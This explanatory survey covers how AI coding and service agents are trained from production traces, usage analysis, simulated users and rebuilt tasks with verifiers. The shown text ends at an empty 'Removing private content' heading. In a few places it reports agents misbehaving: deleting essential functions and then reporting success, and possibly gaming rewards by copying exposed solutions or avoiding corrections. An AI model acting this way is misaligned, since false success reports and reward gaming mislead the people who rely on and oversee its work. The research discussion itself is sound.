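# Training AI agents on production traces, replayed services, digital twins and live use

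## How agents are trained and where training differs from use

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web service. If someone asks a coding agent to fix a crash, the agent reads some files, runs the program, changes a few lines and runs the program again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and context and carries out its tool calls.

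Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a test or a judge scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of this training happens in simulation because a half-trained model could damage a company's live database, and customers won't sit through dozens of attempts at the same refund. But an agent trained only on simulated tasks, tools, services and users can do worse when it works with real ones. A mismatch is any difference between training and deployment that changes how the agent behaves or how well it does.

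### The training loop

*AutoGym* (2026), a paper on automatically generating practice settings for agents, lists three components of a setting: a task specification, an executable environment in which the agent can attempt the task, and a verifier that checks whether the agent succeeded. Barber and Denain gathered input from 18 people at labs and startups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and found that people in the field use the word "environment" loosely. In the broad sense, it means the task, starting state, tools and scoring together, as a package that can be reset.

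One of their examples is a git repository, a folder of code with its full history, set to a point in that history when some tests fail. The agent has to make the tests pass, and the verifier runs them. Another is a copy of Airbnb's website, where the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates and the verifier checks the answer. When no such check exists, another language model can grade the attempt against a rubric.

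One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the coding model that the company Cursor trained for its own AI code editor, sets this out formally. Given a prompt x, the agent takes a series of actions a₁, …, a_T. Each action makes one or more tool calls and brings back responses y₁, …, y_T. The system samples each action from

π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

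where π is the policy, meaning the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in light of everything that has happened so far. At the end comes the reward, the number that training tries to raise. Cursor's reward depends on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is and how well it follows good engineering practice, with some smaller terms added, such as a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

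A single reward carries little information, because a low score may only mean that the task was hard. So the system runs a group of rollouts on the same task and compares them. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the passing rollouts are 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. The weight update then makes the actions in the passing rollouts more likely and those in the failing rollouts less likely, in proportion to these differences. GRPO, a common algorithm of this type, also divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. Cursor leaves that step out. If all eight rollouts are equally correct and differ only in some trivial habit, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns the habit into a strong training signal.

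When every rollout of a task passes, or every one fails, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. Several of the people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A pass or fail result also doesn't show where a rollout went wrong. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a model that wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. Training pushes the model away from that attempt without showing whether it mixed up the order of operations or added incorrectly. An agent's rollout may contain hundreds of tool calls, and any of them could be the mistake.

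Supervised fine-tuning is the main alternative to reinforcement learning. The developer collects good worked examples, often from a stronger "teacher" model, and trains the model to reproduce them. One good example of a task is enough, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores.

On-policy data comes from the version of the model being trained, and data from any other version or model is off-policy. A company's records of past sessions are mostly off-policy, because an older checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) or someone else's model usually produced them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post on Cursor's site, that off-policy training is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

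### Four parts of the mismatch

The tasks can differ between training and use, as when a model trained on small bug fixes is asked to reorganise a large system. The harness and its tools can also differ. For example, a model may learn to edit files with one command when the product offers another. Outside services and their data, such as monitoring systems, ticket trackers and customer databases, may be missing from training or present only as small, clean imitations. Users' behaviour can differ too, including how they word a request, what they leave out, whether they answer questions and whether they interrupt halfway.

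One bug report in Cursor's technical report contains all four. It comes from CursorBench, an internal test suite that the company builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. The user writes that a scoring job ended with an error for failing after three attempts, although the second and third attempts had succeeded. The user points to 35 lines of one file, asks whether there is "some bug in this", and tells the agent to look at the logs from Datadog, a service for monitoring running software, and fix the problem.

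Those 35 lines contain a loop that retries a scoring request up to a fixed number of times. Each pass opens a tracing record with `using`, a recent addition to JavaScript and TypeScript that closes a resource automatically when its block of code ends. The fault lies in esbuild, a build tool that rewrites newer syntax so that older systems can run it. In the code esbuild generated, the variable that stores an error isn't reset between passes. If the first attempt fails, the cleanup code therefore throws that error again on later attempts, even when they succeed. The user's 35 lines don't show this fault, so an agent has to check the code against the logs to diagnose it, and ignore unrelated warnings there from production services.

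This task requires investigating source code, logs and a build tool, so practice on isolated bug fixes would be poor preparation. The harness matters because the user attached the file and the log folder with @ references, and a model trained in other software may never have seen how Cursor presents them. The Datadog logs are the outside data, and replacing them with a tidy synthetic log would remove much of the difficulty. The user gave a short description and pointed at the wrong place. They could also have answered a question, which is impossible with a saved prompt.

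In another CursorBench task, the user wants a count rather than a bug fix. They paste in a few lines of garbled chat output, in which each line repeats the one before and adds a little, and ask how common this is across 954 saved responses. The agent has to work out the pattern, write a program to detect it and tune that program until the count is exact. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview with the Cursor engineer who maintains the benchmark, describes two more tasks. In one, the user pastes in an error trace with the single word "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong module, which tests whether the model will challenge them.

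### How far real requests are from benchmark tasks

Cursor found that its engineers' requests called for much larger code changes than tasks in public benchmarks, and were much shorter. The reference solution to the median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, two public sets of tasks drawn from issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. The median prompt is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

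These numbers need some care because the benchmark is Cursor's own. Its staff chose the tasks from their own sessions, and outsiders cannot inspect them. Epoch AI also publishes the scores, but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard. There is a decent reason for the secrecy, since OpenAI found that leading models could produce SWE-bench Verified's reference solutions from memory and stopped reporting results on it. Still, people who build coding agents may give them bigger jobs, with shorter instructions, than most programmers do. The figures also date from March 2026 and describe CursorBench-3. Cursor has since moved to version 4.1 and added planning, code review, instruction following and long-running jobs.

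*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check with open data. It classifies the information in 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. About 88% of the requests contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. This agrees with Cursor's finding that real requests give less information than benchmark problems, but the difference in length was much smaller than Cursor's. Real requests had a mean length of 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for the benchmarks. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing these means with Cursor's medians, since a few users who paste in long error logs can raise a mean considerably.

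Kim and colleagues then measured how much the sparseness hurts performance. They rewrote 381 benchmark problems in the style of real requests, kept the underlying task and the reference solution the same, and ran seven models on both versions. Every model did worse on the rewritten problems, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The drop came mainly from missing content, and casual wording by itself made little difference. For bug fixes, adding a statement of what the program should do instead raised scores by about 8 points, while adding steps to reproduce the bug made requests longer with no measurable benefit.

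I would not read the whole drop as a failure of the models.

Some of that drop may come from the benchmark's tests, since a sensible solution can fail if they require a particular behaviour that the shortened prompt no longer mentions. Cursor similarly complains that public benchmarks tend either to penalise valid alternatives or to specify the task so fully that nothing is left to interpret. The experiment also tested finished models, so it doesn't show how many of the lost points models would regain if they were trained on terse requests.

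### Simulating the person

Developers can collect and reuse terse prompts, but it is harder to reproduce a user who reacts to what the agent does. Jackson and colleagues argue that coding suits reinforcement learning because developers can imitate the agent's working environment much more closely than in robotics, and that most of the remaining difficulty is in simulating the user: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." A language model can play the user, but any simulated user introduces modelling error. They conclude that Cursor should also train on the reactions of real users. Cursor has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it has many users to learn from.

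The claim about simulated users has independent support, at least in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model normally plays an airline or retail customer and an agent tries to help. They compared these people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the simulators. The simulated customers were too easy to serve, since they gave their details up front and stayed polite when things went wrong. About 29% of the human turns were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the models playing the customer.

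Four models that their developers had fine-tuned to behave like users erred in the other direction, with success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions. Prompting another model to act more like the people in the study made some of its habits more human but reduced its overall resemblance to them. The participants were also playing a part, so they may differ from customers with real money at stake, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to coding. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) points out that developers use simulated users in reinforcement learning as well as in tests, so the result still matters for training. If simulated customers volunteer everything, training gives an agent little reason to learn to ask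 questions.

The other half of Cursor's argument, that the computer is the easy part to reproduce, holds better for coding than for office work. A container with a repository behaves much like a programmer's machine, but a convincing copy of a company's sales or accounting system takes far more effort to build. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many of the website clones on offer are too buggy to be useful.

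Developers have at least one method for each part of the mismatch, and most of the methods leave some other part as it was.

| Method | Part of the mismatch it addresses |
|---|---|
| Analysing usage across many sessions | Tasks |
| Turning recorded sessions into practice tasks | Tasks, including how users word them |
| Learning from user corrections | The user |
| Training inside the shipped product's own software | Harness and tools |
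| Recording service traffic and replaying it | Outside services and their data |
| Building working copies of company systems | Outside services and their data |
| Updating a deployed model from live use | All four, and the user above all |
| Fine-tuning an agent for one customer | That customer's tasks, tools and data |

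## Finding out what agents are used for without reading individual sessions

A developer has to know what people ask its agents to do before it can train them on the right tasks. Sessions contain proprietary code, customer records and personal details, and there are far too many for staff to read. Developers therefore have a language model read the sessions and give staff only totals and short descriptions of large groups of them.

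### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). A model first extracts facets from each conversation, which are attributes such as the language or the user's task. Ordinary code supplies facets that only need counting, such as the number of turns. The model is instructed to leave out private details, so a session about a crash in one clinic's booking system might become "fix an error in a scheduling application".

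An embedding model then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm uses these numbers to group the descriptions into k clusters. It picks k starting centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

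Next, a model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to omit anything private. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts, since one busy user can produce hundreds of similar conversations. Another model then audits the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. Clio arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

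Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The 94% figure applies only to topics, and real conversations are messier than synthetic ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, yet each is assigned to a single cluster. It also warns that the original accuracy figures were not validated for questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt.

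### Clio on coding agents

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and applied it to agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. Fixing broken code accounted for 26% of sessions, writing new code for 25%, operating software (for example, deploying or configuring it) for 17%, planning or exploring for 14%, and data analysis and prose for 13%. The remaining 5% were testing and coordinating other agents.

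Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions devoted to fixing bugs fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to operating software rose from 14% to 21%. By April, a training mix based on the October figures would have given bug fixes about 1.7 times their actual share.

Counting tool calls gives more weight to long jobs, because they produce more calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models, and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half. In such a count, a single code migration with 100 calls weighs as much as ten customer queries with ten calls each. Anthropic had little choice, because it can't reliably group these customers' calls into sessions. For choosing training tasks, a count of requests is more useful, since each rollout starts from one request.

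Clusters are also a poor way to measure how much of the use each topic accounts for. Two runs over the same data produce different clusters, and small changes in wording can split one topic across several clusters. Anthropic's appendix recommends using clusters to discover topics and a classifier with fixed categories to count how often each one occurs.

Sorting conversations into fixed categories can cause errors. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups pose questions about its usage data. One of them, the AI evaluation organisation METR, studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. The groups saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The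 groups had practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Anthropic's data.

### Why a minimum cluster size is not a guarantee

In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google compare Clio's protection to k-anonymity, which requires every released item to apply to at least k people. Differential privacy is a stricter standard that limits how much the published result can depend on any one record.

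Let M be the whole procedure, from raw conversations to published summaries, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Leaving aside δ, which is a small allowance for exceptions, ε = 1 means including a conversation can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak.

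Suppose a system publishes clusters of 50 or more conversations. If exactly 50 conversations are about some rare topic, removing one keeps the cluster from being published. The probability that it appears falls from 1 to 0, so the differential privacy formula requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. That holds only when δ is 1, which provides no protection.

The system can solve this problem by adding random noise to the count before comparing it with the minimum. The noise is a whole number n, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|n|). At ε = 1, a cluster of 50 then appears about 73% of the time and a cluster of 49 about 27% of the time. Seeing the cluster therefore no longer proves that the fiftieth conversation exists. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 2.7, the most the definition allows.

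A minimum size also doesn't stop a summary from repeating a detail from just one of 500 conversations. Clio uses instructions and an auditing model to prevent this, but neither has a provable failure rate. Percentages can also reveal information about a single conversation. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium, so the remaining one must be high. Anthropic considers this harmful only if it helps to expose a person or organisation.

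Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical chats. Private details leaked in up to 65% of cases despite layered protections, including a minimum cluster size. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London audited the data from Anthropic's pilot and could not identify any user, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an adversary.

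### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Urania follows the same outline as Clio but adds noise wherever information could leak. It finds the cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means and adds noise to each cluster's size before applying the minimum size. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. The model that writes the summary receives only those keywords, so it cannot copy private sentences from the conversations. The ε of the whole system is the sum of the ε values of its steps.

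Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chats and measured how many topics from a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. They then used a language model to choose between summaries of the same conversation.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics recovered | Judge preferred the private summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 91% | – |
| 10 | 5 | 72% | 62% |
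| 8 | 4 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% | 64% |

The judge's preference is of little help in choosing training tasks, because both kinds of summary were poor, averaging below 1.4 out of 5 when scored separately. Coverage matters more, because nobody builds an environment for a topic that is missing from the clusters. At the strictest privacy setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so someone who uses an agent every day gets less protection than the ε suggests.

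Google uses Urania on its own data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to people's requests for AI-generated images.

A newer method, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), starts from the questions the analyst wants answered. A model turns those questions into attributes, such as task type and requested format, and builds a hierarchy of categories for each. *SHIP* then releases an artificial table whose rows match no real person but whose totals and relationships between columns stay close to the real ones. At ε = 1, an AI agent given only this table answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6% when given only Urania's output.

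Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours SHIP, which they designed to answer questions set in advance, whereas Urania is for open exploration. But a developer choosing a training mix mostly has questions of the first kind, such as what share of requests are code reviews and in which programming languages, and a table can show this directly.

### From usage shares to training weights

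Once a developer knows the shares, the correction is simple arithmetic. For each category c,

weight(c) = share in use(c) / share in training(c)

Take an invented training set that consists mostly of bug fixes, for an agent whose users mostly ask questions about their code.

| Category | Share in training | Share in use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| New features | 30% | 30% | 1 |
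| Questions about code | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The developer can draw tasks in proportion to these weights, or multiply each task's contribution to the update by its weight. Either way, the average reward over the training tasks becomes an estimate of the average reward in use, because multiplying each category's training share by its weight gives its usage share. This works only if the training tasks within each category resemble the real ones. For example, giving more weight to fully specified bug reports won't prepare an agent for a user who types only "fix".

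Weights can't create tasks, either. If 1,000 training tasks follow the proportions above, only 100 are questions about code, and a weight of 4 makes the agent practise on each one four times as often as before. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice in its reinforcement learning, and under that rule the developer would have to build 300 more code questions. If training has no tasks in a category, the formula divides by zero and can't produce a weight.

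Cursor built the task mix for Composer 2 to reflect the most common uses of its product, including many kinds of work that popular benchmarks leave out. Later in training, it departed from the usage shares and drew harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns in a rollout. This makes sense because an agent learns nothing from requests it always handles correctly, however common they are.

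### What developers ask for in JetBrains sessions

The kinds of work users request also differ from those in benchmark tasks. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 sessions from programming tools made by their employer, JetBrains. They needed only the users' roughly 14,000 messages, and had a language model assign each message one of 16 labels. They labelled the tasks in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro the same way.

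New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro (54.7% and 39.1%), but 44.8% of the messages in the real sessions (18.9% and 25.9%). Users also asked the agent to explain code, plan changes, review work, tidy up existing code and run commands. If a developer trained on SWE-Bench Pro's mix, the formula above would give new features a weight of about 0.35, bug fixes about 0.66, and everything else about 9 on average.

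The labels are approximate. Three different models agreed on 76% of them on average, and Slinko and colleagues had no human labels to check them against. Errors at that rate could shift individual categories by several points but could hardly explain a gap this wide.

They also looked at the order of requests. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in these people often moved from a feature request to a question, then to a plan or a review. Slinko and colleagues call this pattern a task flow and describe it with three distributions, for session length (L), task type (T) and the transitions from one type to the next (R). To compare a benchmark with real use, they compute

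score = 100 · (S_L · S_T · S_R)^(1/3)

where each S is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Because the formula multiplies the three parts, a complete failure on one brings the score to zero. SWE-Bench Pro scores zero against the longer sessions, since all its tasks consist of a single message.

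Their method for closing the gap, SWE-TaskFlow, keeps each benchmark task's code and tests but has a model split the original description into three messages. For some tasks, the model also adds questions about the code whose answers a script can support with evidence. Splitting alone gave a score of 59.6, and adding the questions raised it to 77.8. In trials with four models on 700 tasks, splitting roughly doubled the cost of running the agent but had no consistent effect on how many tasks it solved. Slinko and colleagues tested finished models, so we don't yet know whether training on realistic task flows makes a better agent.

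SWE-TaskFlow leaves out requests for plans and code reviews because there was no automatic way to check them. Training has the same problem, because even if usage data shows strong demand for planning, there is no dependable reward to train on without a verifier.

The share of sessions that goes to each kind of use at one company doesn't transfer well to another. Slinko and colleagues labelled three public collections of coding sessions and found a different mix of activities in each. In one of them, SWE-chat, running commands and planning dominated.

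### What usage shares leave out

The size of a cluster shows how often people ask for something, but not whether they get it. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic judged success separately, using a model that read each transcript and looked for evidence such as passing tests. By the strictest measure, 15% of sessions with novices succeeded, compared with 28 to 33% of those with more experienced users. This method doesn't capture what happened after the session, such as whether anyone kept the code. A developer needs to know both how common a task is and how often it fails, because a moderately common task that fails half the time may deserve more training than a very common one that rarely fails.

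Requests also depend on what people think the agent can do. Someone whose agent failed at a database migration last year may not have asked for one since, which makes migrations look unimportant in the usage data. Anthropic found in early 2026 that users gave Claude Code less independence than its models could handle. A training mix that copies current usage may therefore neglect work that people would give the agent if it were better at it.

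Rare requests can also matter a great deal. Slinko and colleagues give destructive commands and security reviews as examples, and recommend testing them separately because any method that matches observed frequencies gives them almost no weight. Clio can miss rare requests too, because it drops small clusters by design.

The largest gap is probably that the developer cannot analyse some users' sessions at all. The original Clio study left out business customers, and METR's sample included only consumer users who had opted in to sharing their data. The Claude Code study also excluded sessions in which a program runs the agent with no person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Companies with the strictest privacy terms are likely to have unusual internal systems, so the missing sessions may differ most from the tasks a developer already has.

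## Turning recorded sessions into tasks an agent can practise on

If training has too few tasks of some kind, the developer can build more from production traces, the records of real sessions. A trace contains only one finished attempt, so it can't serve as a task on its own. An agent in training has to start from the files the user had, choose its own steps and receive a score at the end.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, define a task as

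b = (x, E₀, V, m)

Here x is an instruction that makes sense on its own, E₀ is the initial workspace, V is an automatic verifier, and m is metadata, such as the type of work, that helps the developer sample a balanced set. They built 281 such tasks from sessions in which a company's employees used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that edits files, runs commands and calls other tools.

In one of these tasks, the agent has to stop a program from leaking login tokens. When a connection to the messaging service Lark fails, the program copies Lark's raw error message, which may contain a token, into its own error. The workspace holds the faulty file, which already has a function for cleaning such messages. The verifier runs the tests and checks that the raw message is gone, that several named functions still exist and that a failed connection still raises an error. Eighteen attempts passed and 26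 failed. In some of the failures, the agent made roughly the right edit but left out a confirmation message that the verifier required. In others, it deleted essential functions and then reported success.

### Choosing sessions

The first filters are usually simple rules. For *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Meta took coding sessions from public collections and kept those with several genuine user messages, code edits and an identifiable public repository. A language model then rejected sessions whose main product depended on something outside the repository, such as a deployment, a private password or a live service.

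About half of their sessions came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset collected from developers who opt in by installing a logging tool called Entire. The tool links each session to the developer's commits (saved versions of the code) and records which lines the agent wrote. The dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026, but the benchmarks built on it so far used an earlier release of 5,851.

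*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) uses production logs at Meta, starting with code changes that developers made with an agent and merged into the company's codebase. A model sorts each prompt into one of 17 types to decide whether tests could check the result. The model agreed with the joint verdict of two human annotators on 87 of 100 sampled prompts. Ten of its 13 mistakes threw away a usable task, which leaves fewer tasks but does little harm to the ones that remain.

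### Recovering what the user wanted

Users seldom put everything they want into their first message. Lv and colleagues have the request rewritten so that it makes sense on its own. The rewrite clarifies phrases that refer to earlier conversation but adds no hints about the solution. Jha and colleagues keep the developer's exact words, which is possible only because they use only sessions with a single user message.

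A session also may not match a single engineering task. A developer may plan a feature in one session and build it in the next, or finish two unrelated features in one session. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SessionFarmer, which therefore joins related sessions into a work episode with a single goal.

SessionFarmer relies on the checkpoints that Entire saves at each commit. A checkpoint lists every session that was open at the time, including ones that had nothing to do with the code. SessionFarmer links neighbouring checkpoints if they are at most 24 hours apart and share a session. A model then reads each session alongside the code changes and votes three times on whether the session contributed to them. The session is kept only if all three votes are positive and cite specific events. Two independent model runs then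 divide the checkpoints into episodes, and an episode is kept only if both runs choose the same start and end.

One chain of four checkpoints, spread over 20 hours, contained documentation, a change to webhook filters, a container image for worker programs and a scheduling feature. SessionFarmer turned the container image and the scheduling feature into separate tasks. It discarded the documentation and also the webhook change, which was under its 100-line minimum.

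For each episode, a model reads the full transcripts and writes one complete task statement, citing the user messages behind every requirement and leaving out anything the user later withdrew. In 88% of the finished tasks, at least one requirement came from a message after the first, and about 14% of tasks spanned several sessions. Lu and colleagues also had the model write statements from less of the transcript. For tasks spanning several sessions, statements based on the opening message alone fully covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 54% for the first session and 75% for the whole episode. They attribute the remaining gap to strict grading of paraphrases and to user questions that weren't about changing code.

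They also asked four engineers to audit 28 tasks made from sessions at their own company. The engineers accepted the episode boundaries in 95% of reviews. They accepted every task statement they got to, and rated 85% of those statements an exact match. This is good evidence that the method recovers what people were working on, though it comes from only one repository.

The complete statement is also less realistic than the conversation it replaces. Its median length is about 350 words, while the median prompt in Cursor's benchmark was 390 characters, or perhaps 70 words. An agent trained on such statements practises following full specifications, which few users write.

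### Keeping the conversation by simulating the user

SWE-Together keeps the requirements spread over several turns. The agent receives the user's real first message, and a language model plays the user from then on. Replaying the original follow-ups would not work, because a new agent takes different steps. A message such as "you forgot the tests" would be wrong if the new agent had already written them.

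Wu and colleagues therefore have a model analyse the original session and record the user's goal, their constraints and what prompted each follow-up. After every agent turn, the simulator receives this analysis, a summary of what the agent just did and a record of its own earlier decisions. It can then ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, tell the agent to check something external or stay silent, which is the default. For example, if the original user saw the first version work before asking for a setting to survive a restart, the simulator should also wait for a working version before asking for this.

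They tested the simulator's faithfulness in two ways. The first, intent coverage, compares its messages with a list of the requests in the original session:

intent coverage = 0.7 × recall + 0.3 × precision

Recall is the weighted share of the original requests that the simulator conveyed, and precision measures how far its messages stayed within what the user had asked for. Coverage was similar for all seven agents tested (0.68 to 0.72), which makes comparisons between them fairer. But recall was only 0.71 to 0.74, so the simulator failed to convey more than a quarter of the original requests, by weight. An agent may therefore lose marks for not acting on a request it never received.

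In the second test, four people saw pairs of transcripts, one with the real user and one with the simulator, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the simulated transcript in 46% of 312 judgements (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. But a simulator that sounds like a user can still be easier for an agent to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues compared agents' success with real and simulated users in customer service, but Wu and colleagues did not make that comparison.

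Their simulator also can't interrupt the agent mid-turn, edit files or look at the screen. Users in SWE-chat interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns, and Baumann and colleagues found that they pushed back through corrections and complaints far more often, after about 46% of prompts. (Those replies can also supply training labels directly, without a rebuilt task.)

The simulator lets researchers measure how much help an agent needs. Wu and colleagues count each explicit correction as 1 and each gentler nudge as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the seven models, needed 1.38 corrections per task on this measure, and MiniMax-2.7, the weakest, needed 2.17. A developer could subtract a similar count from the reward, although an agent might then learn to avoid provoking corrections instead of doing better work.

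### Rebuilding the starting workspace

For code in a public repository, the starting files are easy to get from the version history. The programs installed on the developer's machine are harder to recover. SessionFarmer searches the session for commands that the repository's files don't account for, such as a database client, and checks that each proposed program appears in the transcript. It found at least one such program in 179 of its 242 public tasks. An agent then builds a container, and the system tests it without network access on the code from before and after the work. Only one of 338 episodes failed at this stage.

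At Meta, the build tools for an old version of the codebase may no longer work, so Jha and colleagues take today's code and reverse the developer's change. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this preserves a task's difficulty. It similarly removed old changes from up-to-date repositories, but worked from merged pull requests (changes that a project's maintainers had accepted) instead of sessions. Four agents solved 41.1% of the tasks in both the original and the reconstructed versions, and the results agreed on 89.7% of individual tasks.

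Reversing a change can also expose the solution to the agent. Jha and colleagues warn that a tool for showing local edits might display the reversal, and the agent could copy the solution from it. That would inflate benchmark scores, and in training it would teach the agent to check that tool first. Their method also doesn't yet restore the developer's uncommitted edits, so the agent starts from a cleaner copy of the code than the developer had.

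Outside services are the hardest part to rebuild. Lv and colleagues replace a private service with saved stand-in data when they can, and otherwise drop the task.

### Writing a verifier and testing it

Coding tasks usually need two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails on the starting code and passes after a correct solution is applied. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after, which shows that the agent hasn't broken something that already worked. The basic check on any verifier is to run the tests before and after applying a known solution. Qi and colleagues run them on the working code, again after removing the change, and again after restoring it. They keep the task only if the tests pass, then fail, then pass again.

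Each candidate test needs more than one run, because a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Jha and colleagues at first ran each test once on the starting code, and some failed because a machine had run out of memory or time. These looked like fail-to-pass tests, but they later passed even when the agent had changed nothing, so in training they would have rewarded it for doing nothing. The team now has a model select the relevant tests first, then runs only those, several times each. On the same source material, the new procedure produced 132 tasks instead of 108.

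Many sessions leave no suitable tests, so a model has to write them. In 58% of SessionFarmer's public tasks, the original developer's change touched no test files. Another model looks for gaps in the new tests by making mutants, which are copies of the correct solution that each break one requirement. In one task, a server had to admit everyone if its list of permitted addresses was empty, but block outsiders if the list contained only address ranges. One mutant admitted everyone in both cases, and the first tests missed it because they tried only lists that mixed ranges with single addresses. Across all tasks, the first test suites missed 271 of 1,307 mutants, and the model that wrote the tests had to revise them until they caught every mutant.

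SessionFarmer then has an agent attempt the task without seeing the tests. The model that wrote the tests reads this attempt and judges whether it is correct. If the test results don't match its judgement, it revises the tests.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect on 30 tasks whose tests this process had changed, using GPT-6 Astra to label attempts as correct or incorrect. On attempts by GPT-5.6 Terra, the refined tests rejected 34% of correct solutions, down from 68%, but accepted 24% of incorrect ones, up from 8%. They were more accurate overall than the original tests, and about as accurate as those of established benchmarks.

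Error rates like these would still be a serious problem in training. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. At the refined rates, the tests would on average pass 1.3 of the two correct rollouts and 1.5 of the six incorrect ones, so more than half of the rewarded attempts would be wrong. These rates come from 30 tasks whose first tests had needed repair, and they may well be lower on other tasks. Still, a verifier that is good enough to rank finished models may not be good enough to train one.

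A language model can act as the verifier when tests don't suit the task, but it needs a record of what the agent did. Lv and colleagues compared two model judges' verdicts with human ones on all 281 tasks. A judge given only the agent's final output agreed with people 32% of the time, compared with 82% for one also given tool activity and the results of checks. The first judge's most common mistake was failing to recognise completed tasks. It missed 65% of them, compared with 12% for the second.

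SWE-Together scores the final code with a model that follows a fixed rubric, and only 78% of the original solutions passed. About a third of the goals they missed concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, and code edits alone can't meet those goals.

### Removing private content

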